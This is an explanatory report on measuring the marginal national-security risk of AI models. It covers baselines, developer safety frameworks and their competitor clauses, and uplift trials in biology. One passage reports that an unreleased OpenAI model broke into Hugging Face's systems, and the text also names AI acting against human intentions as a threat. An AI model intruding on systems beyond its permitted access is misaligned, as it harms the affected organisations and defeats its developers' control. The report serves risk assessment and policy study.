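# Estimating the risk AI adds to national security, and matching policy to the evidence

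## What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the harm an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Researchers, AI companies and governments use the idea to judge how dangerous a new model is. Suppose a chatbot gives a user accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and a textbook in the local library holds the same information. The chatbot's marginal risk is any harm it adds beyond what the user could have done with the textbook.

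A chatbot may add no risk even when a would-be attacker uses it. If he would otherwise have gone to the library and got just as far, the chatbot made nobody less safe. Lawyers use a "but-for" test for such cases, which here means checking whether the harm would have occurred without the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats passing this test as the minimum requirement for attributing a harm to a model.

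The chatbot may also have added a great deal. A textbook can't answer follow-up questions or find the mistake in a reader's notes, and some people who would never finish a textbook will question a chatbot for hours. So the library's copy doesn't show that the chatbot added little. How much it added depends on who is asking, what they would have done otherwise, and whether a lack of information was holding them back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that intervening at later stages may be more effective.

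California law takes into account whether dangerous information is already available without AI. SB 53, its 2025 statute on developers of the largest models, covers "catastrophic" risks, roughly those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Legislators added that exclusion to meet opponents' concerns, according to a bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The definition still covers "expert-level assistance" in making a weapon. It is unclear how a court would treat a chatbot that supplies only public facts but arranges them into a tutorial.

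### The formula

Written out, the idea is a subtraction:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system available − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, added up over the ways it could happen. Suppose that without a certain model, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, so the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. With the model available, the chance rises to 1.5% and the expected harm to 15 deaths a year. The marginal risk is the difference, 5 deaths a year. The absolute risk is the total expected harm of a given kind, whatever its cause, which is 15 deaths a year with the model available. The situation without the model is called the baseline, and people disagree about which baseline to use. Marginal risk can also be negative, because a model that helps defenders more than attackers reduces expected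 harm.

Uplift is the improvement in what a person or group can do when they have an AI system as well as existing tools. It is easy to confuse with marginal risk because experiments usually measure uplift. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the standard design with the example of novices with AI models working on the same biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. If the group with AI does better, the difference is uplift. Whether it means more deaths depends on how many people would try an attack and what else they would need.

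The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, emphasizes the gap between uplift and marginal risk. Causing serious harm often requires a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. If AI doubles the number of novices who can plan a weapon, but none of them can get the materials, the uplift is real but the marginal risk is close to zero. A small improvement can also raise the total risk a lot if it comes at the one step that used to stop everyone.

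An estimate of marginal risk needs a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm, to whom, and by what steps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a single ability can require several threat models. A criminal gang and a government might both want software that finds security flaws, but they would use it differently, so the risk estimates would differ.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safeguard is a measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as refusals, filters or restricted access. An open-weight model has trained parameters (its "weights") that anyone can download, so its maker cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. Users can also retrain it until it stops refusing, which is a large part of why people have argued about the marginal risk of open-weight models in particular.

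### Why percentages mislead

Koessler and colleagues insist that the increase in risk be stated in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In a country with 100,000 heart-attack deaths and one shark death a year, the first rise would kill 5,000 more people every year, while the second would kill one more person every twenty years.

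The same thing happens with AI. "The model doubles the risk" omits the original risk, which could be large enough to make the doubling alarming or so tiny that the doubling hardly matters. Small percentages can mislead in the other direction. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. If that means 0.01 percentage points and the weapon would kill a million people, the increase adds 100 expected deaths, which most industries would not consider negligible.

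"Marginal" here means "additional", as it does in economics, not "small". The marginal cost of one more aircraft carrier, for example, is several billion dollars. Marginal risk can be anything from negative to catastrophic. Even small increases can add up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk. If each of ten successive models raised a risk by 5% from its previous level, the total increase would be 63%.

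### Six steps for assessing it

In February 2024, Kapoor and 24 co-authors from universities, companies and non-profits joined the debate over whether developers should release model weights at all. They thought much of the disagreement came from people analysing different parts of the problem. To address this, they proposed six steps adapted from threat modelling in computer security. One case they worked through was automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to search other software for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

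1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or state-sponsored teams.
2. Describe the existing risk, before any open-weight model. Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, since an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to worry about all of them.
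3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not open everything, they run the same search tools on their own code, and some pay outsiders a bounty for reporting bugs.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open-weight model. Closed models were not clearly safer on this point, because a request to find bugs looks much the same coming from a thief or a security engineer.
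5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

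They concluded that the marginal risk was low, which was reasonable given the evidence in early 2024 but is now out of date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes frontier models as particularly capable of finding software vulnerabilities, with further gains in the newest ones. Models with explicit instructions and network access have carried out multistep attacks on their own in practice networks that had no active defences, though they cannot yet complete a whole attack against a well-defended target. Those results concern frontier models in general, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind.

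Defenders can use the same models, so this doesn't prove that the marginal risk is now high. But the fourth step needs a new answer, and the assumption about the balance between attack and defence must now be examined. One merit of the list is that its assumptions are explicit, so a reader can see which part of the conclusion is out of date.

In their other case, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight image models posed a considerable marginal risk. The case concerned digitally altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and one earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them. With open-weight models, however, someone could tune a model to depict a specific person and share it, and people with no skill could then run it on a phone or laptop. Nobody could recall the models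 already in circulation. A new tool can therefore add risk even when an older one can do the same job, if the new one is much easier to use.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their list, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but cannot show on its own that open-weight models have increased the risk to society. Overall, they found that research at the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

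That finding dates from February 2024, and researchers have done a good deal of work since. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI increases expected harm across nine cyberattack scenarios, though it presents its figures as more reliable for ranking risks than as exact amounts. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones, but it cites the 2024 paper for this, so this statement is weak evidence about how much has changed.

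The paper that proposes the six steps acknowledges their limits. The steps assess only risk, so a developer cannot use them alone to decide whether to release a model. That decision also depends on the benefits of release and on what people lose if the model stays closed. The steps also work only for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Which harms, and why they are hard to measure

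The debate concerns fairly few national-security harms. The Frontier Model Forum reports growing agreement among developers on three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure; and AI systems that act against human intentions. Defence and intelligence agencies that use AI also face the risk that errors in their own systems will do harm, even if nobody misuses them.

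The evidence is uneven across these threats. For cyberattacks, some of it comes from real-world use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. For biological weapons, the concern rests more on tests. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Those results fall well short of showing that the models would help, but they offer little reassurance.

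Marginal risk is hard to estimate partly because the worst events are rare. Suppose a certain kind of attack happens once every 50 years on average, and AI doubles the rate to once every 25. The chance of seeing no attack in the next five years falls only from about 90% to about 82%, so an observer who saw none could conclude almost nothing about whether the risk had doubled. Koessler and colleagues note that with so little data from past incidents, estimates have to depend on modelling and expert judgement, which they consider less reliable.

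Adversaries also make risk harder to estimate because they adapt to defences, so their past behaviour is a less reliable guide than the failure record of a mechanical part. They switch tools when a company blocks them, and they keep learning to get around safeguards after a model's release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggests leaving a margin of safety between the measured risk and the risk a developer plans for. Testers also cannot easily imitate attackers. They may lack the time, money or expertise a real attacker would have, and a fully realistic rehearsal of a biological attack would itself be dangerous.

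Finally, some of the evidence is secret. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates whether a system can do something harmful, and how well, from whether anyone actually uses it that way. Evidence of actual use is skewed because people who misuse these systems try to hide it, so the known cases may be mostly the careless ones. What officials do know often stays classified. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. Both are inputs to the formula, and an outside researcher will often have neither.

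## Choosing what to compare the model with

Every estimate of marginal risk depends on which of several baselines is used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with "appropriate base cases". The appropriate case depends on the decision being made, and a different choice can change the result from minimal to substantial.

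Suppose a company asks novices to plan one difficult step of a dangerous procedure, and 45% of those using its new model succeed. This rate and the others in the table are invented.

| Comparison group | Success rate | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the best tools of 2023 | 10% | 35 percentage points |
| Novices with the best AI already available | 43% | 2 points |
| Novices with the company's previous model | 35% | 10 points |
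| Novices with a particular competitor's model | 40% | 5 points |
| Novices with an open-weight model | 30% | 15 points |
| Human experts without AI | 80% | −35 points |

The company could truthfully report any of these differences. If it chose the second, the model would sound almost harmless.

### What each baseline is good for

Alaga and Chen (2025) call the tools of 2023 a "pre-AI" baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. The name is slightly inaccurate, since people already had chatbots in 2023. This baseline suits a government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has made an attack more likely, because it stays fixed while the models improve. But other things change too. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that effect to AI. It would be better to estimate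 what attackers could do today if the only AI they had was from 2023, though that is harder.

A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It suits a company deciding whether one more release would add risk, given that other developers' models will stay on the market. It leaves out the risk that existing models have already added.

A developer's own previous model is a convenient baseline for deciding when to do a new assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes an extra risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But finding that a new model is no worse than the last one is reassuring only if the last one was safe. If the company underestimated the earlier model's risk, using that model as the baseline carries the error over to the new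 assessment.

Comparing a model with a competitor's helps to show whether attackers who lost access to the first could switch to the second. In 2026, after a US order against two Anthropic models, there was a dispute over whether other models could produce the same outputs. However, a competitor's closed model is an unstable baseline, because the competitor could strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it at any time.

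An open-weight model is a more stable baseline, since nobody can recall it. It is a sensible choice when a company decides how heavily to guard its own weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one he can download. But a novice may lack the hardware or the patience to set up a model that a spy agency can run easily.

Human performance is the natural baseline when AI is going to replace people. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, partly because the correct answers needed to score either one are often unavailable. For misuse, comparing a model with an expert on a test captures only part of the risk, because experts are scarce and can refuse to help, while one model can serve thousands of people at once. Anthropic accounts for scarcity in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological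 weapons, which depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with, for example, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold combines a human baseline with a pre-AI one.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a certain kind of attack caused 10 expected deaths a year before modern AI. Ten companies then release models one after another, each more capable than the last, and each release raises the risk by 10%. The first release raises expected deaths from 10 to 11 a year, and the tenth raises them from 23.6 to 25.9. The tenth release therefore adds 2.4 expected deaths a year when measured against a post-AI baseline. After all ten releases, expected deaths are 15.9 a year higher than the pre-AI baseline, and the risk is 2.6 times its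 starting level.

A limit on each release wouldn't necessarily help. If a regulator barred any release from adding more than 3 deaths a year, the first twelve releases would all pass, and by then the risk would have more than tripled. This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about, and it can happen even if every company measures its own contribution correctly.

Increases from real releases may not compound this regularly. A model with no new capabilities may add almost no risk, and better defences may lower the total. The example shows only that small increases can add up to a large total. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used, so a reader may not know whether a reported "small increase" resembles the 2.4 or the 15.9.

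The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. With a moving baseline, however, one irresponsible release changes the comparison for everyone.

### When companies compare themselves with competitors

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they will test for severe risks and what they will do about them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic,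 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The six differ a good deal. Amazon refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include other companies' models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, is much more explicit. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model of high or critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim.

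Under the framework Meta published in February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test could leave two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Meta issued version 1.1 that July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

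Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for comparing themselves with competitors. They argue that once an equally capable model is available without equivalent safeguards, people who want to misuse AI can use that one, so strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm. The argument also appeals to companies because safeguards take time and money, though none of the frameworks mentions this.

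To use the argument honestly, a company would have to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model has really passed the capability threshold. Public claims may exaggerate a model's abilities, and companies struggle to assess even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely needed them.
2. The competitor's safeguards are really weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider may not be able to infer them from the model's behaviour.
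3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company would need to decide what "meaningfully" means and which safeguards it could relax, by how much.

If a company overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards, it will relax its own protections without good reason. Competitive pressure makes both errors more likely. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks don't explain how companies would assess rivals' models and safeguards.

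Even with perfect information, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Some attackers will use whichever famous chatbot they already have, and others may combine models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

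The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second model with the same flaw exposes more people to such advice without making the first model's users any safer. The same is true of loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second model adds nearly its full 1%.

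The underlying problem also arises in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, because the other four were enough. Under the "but-for" test, this argument would clear all five owners. Some courts abandon the test in such cases and hold every owner liable.

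### What has changed since

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its original 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Later versions widened the exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. But it allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

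In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, because catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers and Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down by itself.

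The rewrite gave competitors a larger role in the policy but also made comparisons with them more visible. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is small. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the risk report.

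Anthropic also made two promises about models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Both depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that case but does not promise one.

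OpenAI's competitor clause may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on legal compliance. In August, it said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capability. Neither event has much to do with competitors, but OpenAI could keep, tighten or drop the clause in the rewrite.

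Google DeepMind had already toned down its wording by then. Under its February 2025 framework, whether the company adopted its protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, but still allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

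### Is marginal risk an excuse?

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks the concept gives developers an excuse for dangerous work. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning of a second, equally careless laboratory would not entitle its staff to carry on. "Other people are doing it too" is sometimes a fair defence, but hardly when the public's lives are at stake. Krueger also finds the reasoning uncooperative, because developers should be agreeing with one another not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

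Krueger also has practical objections. There are only about three to ten frontier developers, so as a rough first estimate, one developer's share of the risk is at least a tenth of the total. If the total chance of human extinction were 10%, that share would be at least 1%, an appalling risk to impose on anyone. He accepts that the true marginal figure can be lower, since another developer might cause a catastrophe even if the first did not. A company can also reduce the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps. Two releases that each raise the risk by 4.9% together raise it by about 10%, but each looks half as bad as a single release with the same total effect.

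The best reply is that a company controls only its own actions. If a rival will sell an equally dangerous model regardless, a company that withdraws its own model prevents only the harm that model would add. Anthropic goes further, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

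Krueger's laboratory example is also a weaker objection to using marginal risk than it seems. The second laboratory adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly chance of a pandemic, and a correct marginal analysis would count that increase. The other laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse the added risk, because the two risks barely overlap. A company can claim a small marginal risk only when attackers could do the same harm with someone else's model.

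That answers the charge that marginal risk always excuses bad behaviour, but it assumes that rivals will go ahead regardless. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in their baselines, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. The argument is also no use to a government, which can restrain all the companies in its jurisdiction at once and has no reason to treat their models as given. Krueger's objection is therefore strongest when a regulator adopts a company's baseline.

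### A railway rule, and two numbers

Other industries commonly compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. This is similar to the AI companies' clauses in that the standard for a new system is what is already in use.

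However, a railway that improves its signalling raises the standard for the next one under GAMAB, while a competitor clause can let the developer with the weakest safeguards lower the standard for everyone else. A new train also usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model is often added to those already in use, so a model that is no worse than the last can still increase the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum has suggested a rule closer to the railway one: developers would keep their safety standards at least as stringent as the current industry baseline and share enough information to make that possible. This would work like GAMAB only if "the current baseline" meant good practice and not the worst product on sale.

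Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A simple way to make the baseline clear is to report the increase in risk over each of two baselines. For the tenth release in the example above, the company would write that expected deaths are 15.9 a year higher than they would be without modern AI, and 2.4 a year higher than with only the models already available.

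Readers can use the two figures together to see who needs to act. When the pre-AI figure is large and the post-AI figure is small, holding back one model achieves little, and safeguards are needed across the whole industry. When both are large, the company's own decision matters a great deal. The company should name the models in its post-AI baseline and use the same pre-AI year in every report. If it quietly replaces "the tools of 2023" with "the tools of 2025" in its 2027 report, the pre-AI figure will leave out two years of added risk.

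## Testing whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Novices with AI answer questions about virology far better than novices with only the internet. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were not clearly better at carrying out the lab work. Both results come from tests of mid-2025 models, and people disagree about how the results relate to each other and how much they apply to newer models.

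Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use substitutes. These are, roughly in order from cheapest to most realistic, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models), questioning by experts, written attack plans, trials on a computer, and trials in a laboratory.

### Benchmarks

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%, while the newest models at the time scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

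A low benchmark score is more informative than a high one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, points out that developers used to rely on low scores to help rule out danger. If a model scores below experts on questions about why experiments fail, it probably won't let a beginner do an expert's work. But a model that outscores the experts may still be of little use to a beginner, because an expert wrote the questions with the right details and vocabulary. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Frontier models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the scores can no longer do much to rule out danger.

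Newer benchmarks are closer to daily laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory archives, giving them the records that existed at the time and asking what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of autumn 2026, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

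OpenAI has built tests of this sort too. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 routine tasks that use raw data, because earlier benchmarks relied on charts and images chosen for publication. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6.2 could predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Private data prevent a model from scoring well by repeating memorized answers, but they don't show what a person could do with the model's help.

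### Experts' questions and written plans

Developers also ask specialists to question a model at length and judge whether it would help an attacker. A specialist can follow up on a suspicious answer, which a fixed test cannot do. But the verdict rests on a few people's opinions, usually with no comparison group. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the evaluations behind most of that conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

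In a planning study, people write a plan for a biological attack, with or without AI, and experts grade it. The first well-known studies date from early 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and the research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which teams played attackers. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI found at most a mild, non-significant improvement in accuracy with GPT-4, and RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. These studies were reasonable evidence about the chatbots of the time. They are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are several generations old, and they don't show that current models are harmless.

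Anthropic's planning trials in 2025 had more worrying results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices improved notably with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But earlier uplift studies were small, some with only 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic also reported that even the best AI-assisted plan in its Claude 3.7 trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

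By 2026 Anthropic was running such trials with trained biologists. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average number of critical failures in the protocols participants wrote with each model: 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol with any of them. The Mythos Preview figure suggests real progress, but the averages may be noisy, since failures rose with Opus 4.6, which was probably not worse at biology than Opus 4.5.

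A written plan can't show whether its author could carry it out. Graders may also misjudge which mistakes matter, because someone who tried the plan might notice and fix an error the graders considered fatal, or get stuck on a step that looked easy on paper.

### Trials on a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial of novices for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, together with SecureBio. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and some participants spent up to 13 hours on one problem. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, each working either with or without AI throughout.

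Zhang and colleagues estimate that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times, which is a very large effect. The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which most readers will misunderstand. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%, not 21%.

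On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% with AI, above the experts' 22%, and 5% without it. All these scores look low partly because the format is strict: each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

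Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. So the novices made the results worse, perhaps by overruling good answers or asking poor questions. An attacker could avoid this on a written task by copying the model's answers, but would still have to do any laboratory work himself.

Assisted novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but this result deserves little weight. A few participants had found the full questions online, and the researchers ended that part early.

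One long virology problem is especially relevant to marginal risk because the researchers gave every participant the published paper it was based on. The controls scored 58% and the novices with AI 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of AI's value to a novice may be in finding the right document, and it may add little for someone who already has it. The result is only suggestive, because participants did not receive part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

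Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, which is weaker evidence than showing that they tried something dangerous and succeeded. The participants also knew whether they had AI, and only ten people supplied all the written answers. Still, the effect is so large that these problems are unlikely to account for all of it. AI helped novices a great deal with tasks on a screen by mid-2025.

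### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory work might be different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, their research non-profit, Active Site, had 153 novices work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

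An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. Because the assignment was random, the groups should differ only by chance, apart from their access to AI. Everyone first got four hours of training in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

The five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus made up the "core sequence", which models the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in that cannot replicate on its own. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

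The group with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests in public versions. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not choose a more favorable one later. The staff who graded samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

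The success rates below come from Hong and colleagues and from the team's plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

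Almost everyone failed the core sequence. Four people with AI completed it, and five without.

The best result for AI was in cell culture, where the group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap in success rates at least as large as the one observed, in AI's favour, would arise by chance about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a difference that met the standard. However, the people who kept attending may not be comparable across the two groups, and a team that tests several tasks has several chances of a lucky result.

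Hong and colleagues then looked for weaker signs of help. They divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. They also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance. Together, though, the results fit a modest benefit better than none.

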